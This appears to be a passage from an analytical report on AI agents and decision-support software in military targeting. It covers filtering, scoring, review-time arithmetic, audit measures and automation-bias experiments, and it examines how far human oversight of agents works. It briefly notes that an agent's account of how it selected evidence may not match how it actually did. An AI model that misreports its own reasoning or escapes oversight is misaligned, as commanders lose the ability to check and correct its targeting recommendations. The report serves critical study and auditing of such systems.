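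The next step is filtering. A patrol once noted that the driver delivers bread to two schools. The software gives free text from a single source a low reliability rating, so it filters out the note. The note is still in a database, but the officer will never see it. It is legally unclear whether the note still counts as information "reasonably available" to the commander.

Filters also steer analysts' attention before there is any suspect. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says on its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its Maven software directs analysts to "abnormal or significant activity" in near real time. The agency's director, Frank Whitworth, told Defense One (2025) that the time between an object appearing and its detection as a potential target had fallen by 80 per cent. This speed is valuable against a missile launcher. But in a city under bombardment, much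 civilian behaviour is abnormal, and whoever or whatever defines "abnormal" determines which civilians come under scrutiny.

Next, the software scores each person. Wood and colleagues report that Israel's Lavender system based its risk scores on phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address. People whose homes have been destroyed also change address often, and the van driver has moved three times. The choice of features therefore affects who looks like a fighter. The score needed to put someone on the list determines how much doubt is acceptable, and lowering it adds names, more of which will belong to people who are not fighters.

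If four hundred people score above the threshold and the officer can review twenty files in a shift, the ranking determines which twenty get any human attention. It can also build in a judgement about proportionality that nobody stated. For example, a formula that ranks people higher when their location is known will favour targets who sleep at home, where a strike would also endanger their families.

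The nomination appears with a photograph, a label and the three items that contributed most to the score. The officer can approve, reject or defer. Wood and colleagues cite research on framing which suggests that the way a recommendation is presented can predispose people to accept it. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* describes more broadly how a system that controls the number and variety of choices can steer people towards ones they would not have made independently, often without their awareness. In the van driver's case, the choices did not include watching him for another week.

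By the time the officer looks at the file, the process has determined who the man is, which evidence counts, how much doubt is tolerable, whose case comes first and what the alternatives are. The officer can still refuse, but even the most careful reading won't reveal the note about the bread, because it isn't in the file.

### What agents add

Ordinary software with a fixed sequence of steps can do all of this. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that agents built on large language models (LLMs) go further. With little human input, an LLM-based agent reads the instruction and the situation, makes a plan, acts on it using tools such as databases or sensors, assesses the results and repeats the loop until it rates the goal as reached.

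A commander could ask an agent for things its programmers had not anticipated, which older systems did not allow. In the middle of an operation, for example, the commander could say that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and ask which one. The agent might detect that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes. Davidovic accepts that agents would do such work better than earlier software, but she claims that the four features that make them useful also transfer authority to them. She means both "normative" authority, to make morally and legally important choices, and "epistemic" authority, to form the beliefs behind those choices.

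The first of the four is initiative. Conventional software consults a human at points its designers fixed, such as when confidence falls below a set level. An agent can instead send another drone, switch to a different analysis or carry on. It might proceed with lower confidence than usual because tree shade altered the colour of a similar vehicle last time. Even if programmers write a rule about when to ask a human, the language model still has to interpret it, so the machine ends up deciding how much evidence is enough.

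An agent may interpret the evidence as well as the rules. It might treat a radar speed of 45 miles an hour and a camera speed of 38 as two measurements of one vehicle. It might also find that a drone counted four vehicles, a patrol mentioned "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request implies a different number, and conclude that the mismatch is itself suspicious. A human analyst would once have drawn that conclusion and could have defended it. Davidovic thinks a language model's variable output and opaque workings make it much harder to say who is responsible when the conclusion is wrong.

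*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945. One set of tests removed between 20 and 80 per cent of the tactical information, and another inserted contradictory reports from apparently credible sources. Systematic loss of information severely degraded the models' performance, although asking models to reason explicitly helped prevent inadvertent breaches of the law. Stronger models have appeared since, and because the benchmark scored tactical decisions, it is only indirect evidence about how well models fuse intelligence.

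When an agent sets its own goals, it affects what the commander's order means in practice. If told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", it may create sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and planning interceptions, then reorder them when a new radar track appears. The agent then holds a large part of the normative authority, because it supplied the working definition of a threat even though the commander wrote the order.

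An agent's memory affects everything else it does. An agent may rate a district as low-threat, then raise the rating six hours later because a new radar pattern matches one that preceded an ambush. It can therefore make different recommendations in two situations that look identical to the officer. Davidovic worries that the officer cannot tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

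*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view from an engineering perspective. Agents construct their own information environment because they choose which sources to query. Introducing them also changes who decides what and who knows what, even where the organisation chart stays the same.

### Whose judgement explains the strike

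Davidovic proposes a minimum requirement that everyone who wants human judgement in targeting should accept, whatever their reasons. Human judgement must be part of both the explanation and the justification of the outcome. She uses "explanation" in the ordinary sense, meaning the factors people would mention first if asked why things happened as they did. A human click does not meet this requirement merely because the strike would not have happened without it.

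She illustrates this with a prosecutor deciding whether to charge a murder suspect. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer used, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor brings charges, and the suspect later turns out to be innocent. Anyone asking why an innocent person faced trial would look first at the officer's omission, because the prosecutor's signature on the charges explains very little.

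By this test, software clearly displaced the officer's judgement in the case of the van driver, who died because it attributed his cousin's calls to him and dropped the note about the bread. If the officer had seen the note, decided that the bread round was a cover story and approved the strike, that might have been a terrible mistake, but it would have been the officer's own, and the officer's reasoning would be central to any account of it.

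The test is harder to use than this pair of cases suggests, because the explanation depends on the exact question. For the same strike, the software would explain why the air force hit this man rather than his neighbour, while a commander's wish for an empty street might explain why it struck on Tuesday night rather than Wednesday morning. An auditor therefore has to choose the question in advance, and the most useful one for detecting displacement is why this target was chosen over another.

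Davidovic's argument also has a gap. She establishes that data fusion and analysis are among the main reasons why forces hit one target and not another, but it does not follow that they are the only important reasons, or that nothing a human does afterwards could matter as much. Her conclusion depends on how she answers those who say that humans exercise judgement somewhere else.

### Before, during and after the agent

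The human judgement may have come earlier, when engineers built the agent, testers examined it and a commander gave it a task. Recent diplomatic texts accept that people can exercise judgement before deployment. Davidovic agrees that a human need not decide every step, but she argues that earlier judgement no longer explains a result that is too far removed from it. If an agent has broken the task into parts and revised them from memory, neither the developer's intention nor the commander's explains why it arrived at this particular driver. She does not say where the limit lies, and calls that one of the most important questions in the debate. Her reply is convincing for open-ended tasks such as finding a supply network, but much weaker for an agent told to search one airfield for one type of bomber, because the instruction still explains most of what happens.

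Others would rely on people monitoring the agents. Davidovic takes this objection seriously, but doubts that a human could follow so many steps in real time. Another agent would have to do the monitoring, with a person supervising that agent. That person would judge whether the software was performing as expected, which requires different training from judging whether the van driver is a fighter. Richard and colleagues add that agents' opacity and changing behaviour erode operators' understanding of them and shorten the time in which operators can intervene. They warn against assuming oversight from "the mere presence of an operator". They did not assess methods for testing supervision, which would require experiments with human operators, so the claim that people cannot supervise agents effectively is still a prediction. Davidovic proposes guardrails in parts of the system that no language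 model interprets. One could be a fixed rule that no file reaches an officer until a search for contrary evidence has run.

The most common objection is that a human makes the final decision. Davidovic answers it with the prosecutor analogy, arguing that reasoning over a subset of the data that an agent chose does not amount to human judgement in any substantive sense. This is right about an officer who has only the file, but the analogy treats the evidence as fixed, and a real prosecutor can telephone a witness. An officer who asks for another day of footage, gets it from a source outside the system and changes the decision is again part of the explanation for it. Whether the final decision counts as human judgement therefore depends on what information the officer can get from outside the system, which an auditor can check.

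A more worrying possibility is that the argument proves too much, because it applies equally to human staff. Staff officers have always filtered what commanders see, as they did before the F-16 strike on the compound, and the person who hides the alibi in Davidovic's analogy is human. If selecting the evidence makes the final decision ineffectual, then staff were displacing commanders' judgement long before software agents existed.

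Human staff also filter what a commander sees, so filtering alone doesn't show that software has displaced the commander's judgement. But software can displace judgement from the staff as a whole. When a police officer withholds an alibi, or an analyst decides that a patrol note is worthless, a human judgement explains the outcome, and there is someone to question and blame. When a software agent drops the note, perhaps nobody in the chain considered it. A commander can also ask an analyst what else there was and why it was left out. An agent will answer that question too, but its answer may not match how it made the selection.

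By the same reasoning, older software displaces less human judgement. If a colonel set the threshold score and understood what it meant, the colonel's judgement partly explains why every name is on the list. When an agent sets its own standard for one search, no person has made a comparable choice.

Human staffs also sometimes filter information badly. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that agents could reduce groupthink, favour-chasing and other biases in the advice that reaches decision-makers. If so, an agent might have kept the note that a bored analyst would have thrown away. That would be a good reason to use agents, but they would still be displacing human judgement.

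### What armed forces have said they are doing

Davidovic relies partly on a strategy memorandum that the US Secretary of War signed on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense is now called, set up seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, was to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where "kill chain" means the targeting cycle.

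The memorandum tells officials that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. It requires monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy their systems and how long an operational cycle takes, and it uses usage and "mission impact" to guide later funding. No measure in the document records whether a person changed a decision, although "mission impact" is undefined and could be stretched to include it. The memorandum also says vendors should be able to deliver new models within 30 days of public release. Officials must remove "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification, and contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

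The Department of War launched Agent Network on 25 June. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The department promises rigorous testing and states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and keeps human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". All of this could be true of the van driver's case, because the commander picks from options that agents determine. The release does not explain how agents choose which findings to present, or whether a commander can look at the rest.

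MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, listed "predictive targeting" among the tasks the network would support. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence official outside the programme said that many offices were starting to deploy agents and that there was enthusiasm for letting people build their own. The official conceded that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

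Some military uses of agents have nothing to do with killing. The DefenseScoop article *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that a US Army Cyber Command task force has "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team made up of agents. Some targeting software may contain no agents. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, the battle-management platform made by the defence company Anduril, runs on an LLM-based agent, though she uses Lattice to show what such an agent could do. The Maven Smart System had more than 100,000 users by September 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official crediting the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. The figure doesn't show how many of those targets a person had identified first.

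The record shows that the United States has launched agents that turn intelligence into targeting options. The launch in June bears out Davidovic's April forecast about where agents were heading. The rest is inference from how such agents generally work. No public document shows an agent setting its own standard of evidence for a lethal strike, or using its memory to rank one person above another on a list.

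### Measuring the software's part

Auditors should first measure the share of nominations that software originates. If software first proposed 120 of 200 nominations, the share is 60 per cent. They should also calculate the share for completed strikes, which may be quite different. If software first proposed 45 of the 50 targets struck, that share is 90 per cent, and someone should find out why human proposals so rarely led to strikes.

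It is hard to decide what counts as origination. If an analyst writes up a building because Maven highlighted it, the log will show a human source. A better log would separate three cases: a person found and proposed the target, software drew attention to it and a person proposed it, or software did both. There is a precedent for keeping such records. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that the NGA labels some intelligence products as machine-generated. The label includes a matrix, filled in automatically by the software, that shows whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the product. A high share of software-originated targets does not prove displacement, since reviewers might investigate each proposal from scratch, but the higher the share, the more depends on how they review the proposals.

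The second measure is the reviewer's access to raw and contrary evidence. Auditors can check whether the reviewer can open the original video, intercepts and notes from their desk, and use the logs to see how often anyone does. To check for missing contrary evidence, an independent analyst takes a sample of approved files, goes through everything the force held on each target at the time, and counts the files that omitted something a reasonable officer would have wanted to know. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if the analyst finds no serious omission in 300 randomly chosen files, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

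The software's explanations cannot replace that search. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, would require a human to approve any recommendation that could affect weapons. Each recommendation would come with a justification traceable to the data sources consulted. That requirement is sensible, but the alibi is most likely to be in a source the agent did not consult. The log should therefore list the available sources as well as those the agent used.

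Third, auditors should ask whether the reviewer has any source independent of the system. According to Stanford FSI's article, oversight is plausible when people have their own inputs but may be an illusion when they depend on the same ones as the machine. Consolidation makes independence harder to keep. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. A reviewer may then have two reports on two screens that both rest on one mistaken phone link. To test for independence, auditors can check whether a single error could have produced both reports. They should then report the share of approvals in which the reviewer consulted at least one source that passes this test.

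Finally, auditors should examine candidates that the system left out. They can mix 40 files from the top of the ranking with 40 from well below the cut-off, prepare them in the same format, hide the scores and give them to reviewers in random order. Suppose reviewers approve 36 of the first group and 35 of the second. All those people might be lawful targets, but the ranking, rather than the reviewers' judgement, determined which of them would have come up for attack. A few analysts could also search one district for a day without the system. The auditors would then compare the analysts' list with the system's and investigate the names that appear on only one.

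Running the same checks on files from before the software arrived would supply the baseline. Results for an agent will not stay valid for long. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with memory changes from one week to the next, and the January strategy calls for new models to be in service within a month of their release.

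## When review time runs short

An officer who has no time to watch the raw video gains little from having access to it. Software can write target files much faster than analysts can, but reviewers still read at the same speed, so review becomes the slowest step in the targeting cycle. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that these systems increase the pace and scale of decisions and produce recommendations that are hard to verify independently under time pressure.

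### The arithmetic of a review cell

Review time is the working time a reviewer has for one nomination:

review time = (reviewers × working minutes per reviewer) ÷ nominations

In a hypothetical cell, 10 reviewers each have 600 minutes a day for reviewing, a total of 6,000 minutes. If analysts send them 40 files a day, they have 150 minutes for each file. If software raises the number to 400, they have 15 minutes for each, although the people, the rules and the form they sign are the same.

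Assume a proper review takes 45 minutes, which is enough to watch some of the video, find out who lives nearby and think about the expected deaths. The cell can do 133 of these reviews a day, leaving 267 files without one. It would need 30 reviewers to review all 400 properly.

The average can understate the time available for harder files, because some files are quick to reject. If 300 of the 400 are weak enough to reject in a minute each, 57 minutes remain for each of the other 100.

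The average review time per file can overstate how long reviewers have. If ten reviewers handle 40 files an hour, the average is 15 minutes per file. But if every file needs a legal opinion and only two of the reviewers are lawyers, the lawyers have three minutes per file. Files also tend to arrive in bursts. If 100 arrive in an hour and must be decided within that hour, the ten reviewers have six minutes for each. An auditor should therefore calculate review time separately for each role and for the busiest hours, and exclude time that reviewers spend in briefings or on other work.

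### What gives way

A headquarters that receives 400 files a day but can properly review only 133 must attack fewer targets, find more reviewers or review less carefully.

Attacking fewer targets means letting the reviewers set the pace of the campaign. After three days, 801 files would be waiting, and many of the people and vehicles in the older ones would have moved. Staff would have to update those files or throw them away. The commander would notice, because unused files and idle aircraft are easy to count.

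Finding twenty more trained reviewers takes time and money, and armed forces often want the software partly because it needs fewer people. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists manpower savings among the expected benefits of decision support.

Reviewers can check files less carefully without an order or a budget, and every file still gets signed. Depth of review is therefore probably the first thing organisations cut, although this is a guess about how they behave. A symposium of NATO STO, the alliance's science and technology organisation, raised a similar worry about information warfare, where human factors might become the "first victim of speed (again)". It called for robust ways to measure human control.

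The cell could also review some files properly and others quickly. If 100 files get 45 minutes each, there are 5 minutes for each of the other 300. That may be sensible if an experienced officer picks the 100, for instance by taking every target near a school. But if the software selects the files with the lowest confidence scores, its errors with high scores will get only 5 minutes each.

### Natural and created shortages

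Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between time that is inherently scarce and time that is scarce because of pressure from superiors. In missile defence, time is inherently scarce. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile can't get more time to decide, which is one reason operators of the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have been able to switch on automatic engagement since the 1980s.

People can make terrible mistakes in these conditions even without pressure from above to meet a quota. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Relying more on the system would have been better here, so a lack of time is not always a reason to trust software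 less.

Reviewers run short of time when commanders expect them to keep up with the software. Amoroso and colleagues take their example from press reports about Gaza, including a disputed account of 20-second reviews, but this could happen in any army. If superiors judge a unit by how many targets it produces, a reviewer who sends a file back makes the unit look worse. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, also points to institutional incentives for speed, and fears that human judgement will become "procedural rather than genuinely reflective". The monthly reports on cycle length in the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy create such an incentive.

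An auditor can tell the two kinds of shortage apart by asking what would have happened if the reviewer had taken another hour. The missile would have hit the ship, but the warehouse would still have been there. Many cases fall in between, such as a rocket launcher that may drive away within twenty minutes.

Commanders may reply that they must keep pace with an enemy that is also using AI. Amoroso and colleagues accept that the fear of falling behind already influences the doctrine of the leading military powers, though they want states to resist it. The commanders' argument may be true of a particular enemy and target, and the records can often show whether it is. If a reviewer had 15 minutes to check a file that then waited nine hours for an aircraft, keeping pace with the enemy was not the reason for the short review.

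Planned air strikes often have spare time for review. The American cycle for planning a day's air missions takes 72 hours, so a rushed review of a fixed target in that cycle usually results from someone's choice. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could shorten the cycle considerably. Aircraft could then respond sooner to changes, but reviewers would have less time for a second look.

### When checking uses up the time saved

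Nuclear early warning is the most extreme case of a natural shortage of review time. Leaders have less than 30 minutes between launch and impact. Faster detection gives them more time to think only if it saves more time than people then need to check the alarm.

Suppose human analysts would take 10 minutes to report a launch with confidence, leaving leaders 20 minutes. The software raises the alarm after 2 minutes. If people need 5 minutes to check it, leaders have 3 more minutes than they would without the software. If the check takes 8 minutes, they gain nothing, and if it takes 12, they lose 4 minutes.

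The check is necessary even if the software is very accurate. If a real attack happened once in a thousand years and the software gave one false alarm every ten years, over those thousand years it would raise 100 false alarms and one true one, so about 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. Nobody should launch nuclear weapons on the strength of such an alarm alone, even though one mistake in ten years of constant watching is an excellent record.

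The check also has to support a legal decision. A state that acts in self-defence must consider whether force is necessary and proportionate. Amoroso and colleagues note that the law is unsettled on what happens when a state honestly but wrongly believes it is under attack. They want leaders to have "quality" time to work out what is coming towards them.

Alarms from human analysts also need checking, so the fair comparison is between the total time each method takes to produce an alarm that leaders can trust. Amoroso and colleagues have no measurements of either, and claim only that checking may cancel out the gain in speed.

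An analyst in a targeting cell who spends three hours building a file does much of the checking along the way. She notices that the drivers unload under cover, wonders what the cargo is and rings a colleague who knows the district. If software builds the file in a minute, nobody has learned any of this, and the reviewer has to start from nothing. A thorough review may then take nearly as long as the analyst would have taken to build the file. A reviewer who spends much less time may miss what the analyst would have noticed.

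### What the speed trials measured

The best-known figure for the time and labour that targeting software saves comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With about 20 people in its targeting cell, the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff to draw on. Many people consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in American military history.

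Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The team studied how the corps built the system, and doesn't explain how anyone measured "performance" or how long people spent on each target. It also compares an exercise with a real war. The figure has also changed in retelling. Kahn and colleagues describe a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, whereas Probasco's hundredfold difference is in the number of people.

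If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 did, the human time per target has fallen by 99 per cent. Displacement depends on whether the lost hours were spent copying data between systems or thinking about targets, and the published comparison doesn't show which.

Army leaders hope to go further, with firing units making 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people divided these decisions evenly and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. More people might share the work, and many of the decisions could be quick dismissals, but a 45-minute review of every chosen target would require a very large staff.

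The US Air Force has published more about its methods. In 2025 it ran three trials in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers had about two weeks to build tools with and for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The main accounts are *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) on the first trial, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) on the second, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) on the third.

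| Trial | Task | People alone | With software | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | No absolute time given | Average decision time fell sevenfold; machine errors on par with human ones | Henley |
| July 2025 | Plan strikes on given targets with given aircraft and weapons | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, not all workable | Breaking Defense |
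| September 2025 | Plan sequences of actions that fit the commander's aims | About 19 minutes; 48 per cent of plans viable | Under a minute; 97 per cent viable for the best systems | Henley |

In the first trial, the battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then similar ones with the new software. Practice may therefore explain some of the sevenfold improvement, but probably not all of it. The third trial's comparison is biased towards the software because it compares the best machine results with typical human ones. Still, fewer than half of the human plans were viable, so the slower method was not necessarily safer.

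Accounts of the second trial differ in tone. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* says the software's accuracy was on par with that of humans. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that the machine's plans were not necessarily viable and that the errors were subtle, such as failing to pick the right sensor for the weather. Both accounts could be true, but subtle errors take a reviewer longer to find.

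The volume of output makes bad solutions even harder to find. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. One algorithm in the trial had a validity rate of 70 per cent before a possible adjustment. At that rate, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones. No officer will read 300 options for each problem, so in practice officers have to rely on software to rank them.

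The times for the second and third trials cover making plans, not checking them. If an officer needed two minutes to check each of the ten plans the software wrote in eight seconds, the checking would take 20 minutes, longer than the human staff took to write their three. Checking only the top plan would take two minutes, but then the software would have eliminated the other nine without an officer checking them. The second trial also started with targets that someone had already identified, so its times don't show how long it takes to decide whether a target is lawful.

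Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, expects the human role to change. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he says the computer would make all the recommendations and rank them by priority, while the human "will then just make some final decisions". He calls this being "on the loop", although the person still approves the action.

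### Where the saved time goes

Faster software can preserve or increase the time available for judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, recalls in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the same staff could produce about 33 times as many files with no less analysis in each, or produce the same number and spend far longer analysing each one.

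Beyond that point, any extra speed has to come from cutting the time spent on analysis. CSIS repeats an unnamed official's estimates that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain. If a file used to need 100 hours of work, including 3 hours of analysis, a tenfold gain leaves 10 hours, which is still enough time for the analysis. If the two gains multiply to fiftyfold, only 2 hours are left, less than the analysis alone used to take.

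This does not prove that anyone has cut analysis. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection, the official may have meant elapsed time rather than hours of work, and analysts may think faster when their data are in order. CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike over 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. It says Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no review times that would test that claim.

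Some of the saved time could go towards protecting civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that looks for signs of civilians near a target in reports and other unstructured text, which staff rarely have time to search by hand. Such a search might have found the patrol's note about the van driver's bread deliveries. The magazine saw a demonstration by Palantir, so outsiders can't tell from its account how often the tool finds such details in practice.

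The Air Force makes a similar case. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes the research lead of a later DASH trial, who concluded that a well-designed team of people and machines can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". The article does not report how the operators used the freed resources.

A short final review can also follow a lot of earlier work. The commander who approves the attack on the F-16's compound may need only five minutes, because analysts have studied it for months and a board has already debated it. Counting only those five minutes would badly underestimate how much human judgement went into the strike. But the earlier work counts only if people did it, if it concerned this target, and if it is still current. If fighters have abandoned a hospital since analysts studied it, someone needs to look at it again, even if the earlier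 analysis took months.

### The time criterion and what to log

The time criterion compares the time people spend judging a target with the time needed to judge that kind of target properly. If they now spend less than that, and used to spend enough, lack of time has displaced their judgement. Watson (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that under compressed timelines human agency is "not displaced, but it is conditioned". That may well be true of a reviewer who has 150 minutes and starts from a file written by software, but it is much harder to defend for one who has 72 seconds and can't form a view of a difficult case in that time.

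Too little review time is strong evidence that human judgement has been displaced, but a reviewer who has enough time may still not exercise judgement.

Somebody also has to establish how much time a review needs. Auditors could give experienced reviewers old files whose correct answers are now known, vary the time allowed, and find the point at which more time stops improving their decisions. The result will differ by type of target. Reviewing a strike on a tank in an empty desert might take two minutes, while reviewing one on a man in a block of flats might take several hours.

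A headquarters would have to keep the following records for an auditor to apply the criterion:

| Record | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|
| Reviewers on duty in each role, and the minutes they had for reviewing | A shortage across the whole cell from a shortage of, say, lawyers |
| When each reviewer opened and closed the file, and which evidence they looked at | Reading from leaving a file open on the screen |
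| Human time spent on the target at each earlier step, by task | A short look after long human work from a short look after none |
| The deadline, who set it and why | A natural shortage from a created one |
| When the attack took place | A real emergency from a file that waited for hours |
| Every file that reviewers rejected, sent back or allowed to expire | Quick dismissals from quick approvals |

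A log that recorded only the length of the final review would make two very different decisions look identical. Suppose each final review took four minutes. In the first case, analysts had already worked on the file for 60 hours over three weeks, and the reviewer looked at that morning's video to make sure nothing had changed. In the second, software produced the file at 09:02. The reviewer opened it at 09:40, looked at none of the sources and approved it at 09:44 for an attack that took place at nine that evening.

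Such logging seems feasible, at least in a laboratory. In the later DASH trial, software displayed real-time measurements of the process for each run, with and without the new tools. The Air Force has also mapped more than 50 decision points in command and control, which could help auditors sort the time people spend by task. Marijan wants the records to support independent review as well as internal record-keeping. Without independent access, the commander who set the output target would also check whether it left enough time.

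## When people defer to the recommendation

A reviewer who has the raw video and enough time to watch it can still approve a target file that the video contradicts. Suppose the officer with the warehouse file now has both. The software has labelled the building an ammunition store, with a score of 94 out of 100. Twenty minutes into the footage, a sack splits on the loading ramp and white powder spills out. The officer notices, assumes the software must have drawn on better information, and approves the strike.

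### Errors in both directions

The officer has shown automation bias, which Kahn and colleagues divide into two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on incorrect guidance, as the officer did with the flour. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, the software might show a red warning when a target is close to a medical site. A clinic opened beside the warehouse last month, but nobody has added it to the database, so no warning appears. Two ambulances are visible in the photograph, but the officer has come to rely on the warning and doesn't look for them.

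Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards. The software made no recommendation about the clinic, so the mistake will not appear in any log of accepted and rejected recommendations.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which a person rejects a machine's correct advice. If software correctly advises that an approaching aircraft is an airliner, a person who rejects the advice may kill everyone on board. The same failing can look like harmless caution when it prevents a strike. For example, a reviewer who felt embarrassed over the software last month might reject an accurate file on a real ammunition store, and nobody gets bombed.

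People can agree with a machine without being biased. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots launching from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. An officer who accepts a false label also isn't showing automation bias if the video that disproves it is on a network the officer can't reach, because automation bias describes what people do with evidence they have.

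### The West Point experiment

The most direct evidence on future officers comes from an experiment that Kahn and colleagues ran in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part in return for a very small bonus to their marks. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

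Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They went by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They started with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder, with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some of the features partly or wholly hidden.

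In most test rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They also randomised whether the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because in the harder rounds one feature was completely hidden and participants could not check the advice against the picture. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0 per cent), and cadets did so in 20 of 516 (3.9 per cent). The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 45.1 per cent for the public and 44.4 per cent for the cadets.

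The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but this made virtually no difference to the public. Both groups treated the AI and the human analyst much the same. This suggests that much of what people call automation bias may be a readiness to accept advice from any source that sounds competent, whether human or software.

### What the percentages count

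The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. If the random draw made about half of the advice wrong, the public received wrong advice in roughly 796 rounds and followed it in 143 (18 per cent). The cadets received wrong advice in about 258 rounds and followed it in 20 (just under 8 per cent).

Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the wrong-advice rounds alone, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes to AI. They estimated that the public switched to the wrong advice in 18.2 per cent of these rounds (95 per cent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and the cadets in 8.3 per cent (4.4 to 12.1). These higher figures are a better guide for commanders to how often a wrong recommendation will mislead a reviewer. They may still be too low, because in some rounds the participant's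 first answer already matched the wrong advice, so they could not switch to it.

The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. If the AI's advice was correct in about 796 of the public's rounds, the 718 that the researchers counted as aversion would mean that people rejected good advice nine times out of ten. The cadets' figures, 229 out of about 258, give nearly the same rate. The researchers probably counted every round in which the advice was right and the participant did not switch. Someone who called an aircraft friendly, heard from the AI that it was friendly and kept that answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

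Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer, but they still conclude that participants were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The published numbers don't support that conclusion if agreement is treated as rejection. The finding on wrong advice doesn't have this flaw, because participants were counted only if they changed a correct answer.

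### How far the result reaches

Cadets are not serving officers, and those who volunteered may have been more interested in the subject than those who did not. Misidentifying a picture in a survey also has no consequences. The two surveys took place three years apart, and in between many people first encountered AI through ChatGPT. The researchers argue that the task itself did not change and that the average person still knows little about AI. That is reasonable, but a new survey of the public would be better evidence. The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

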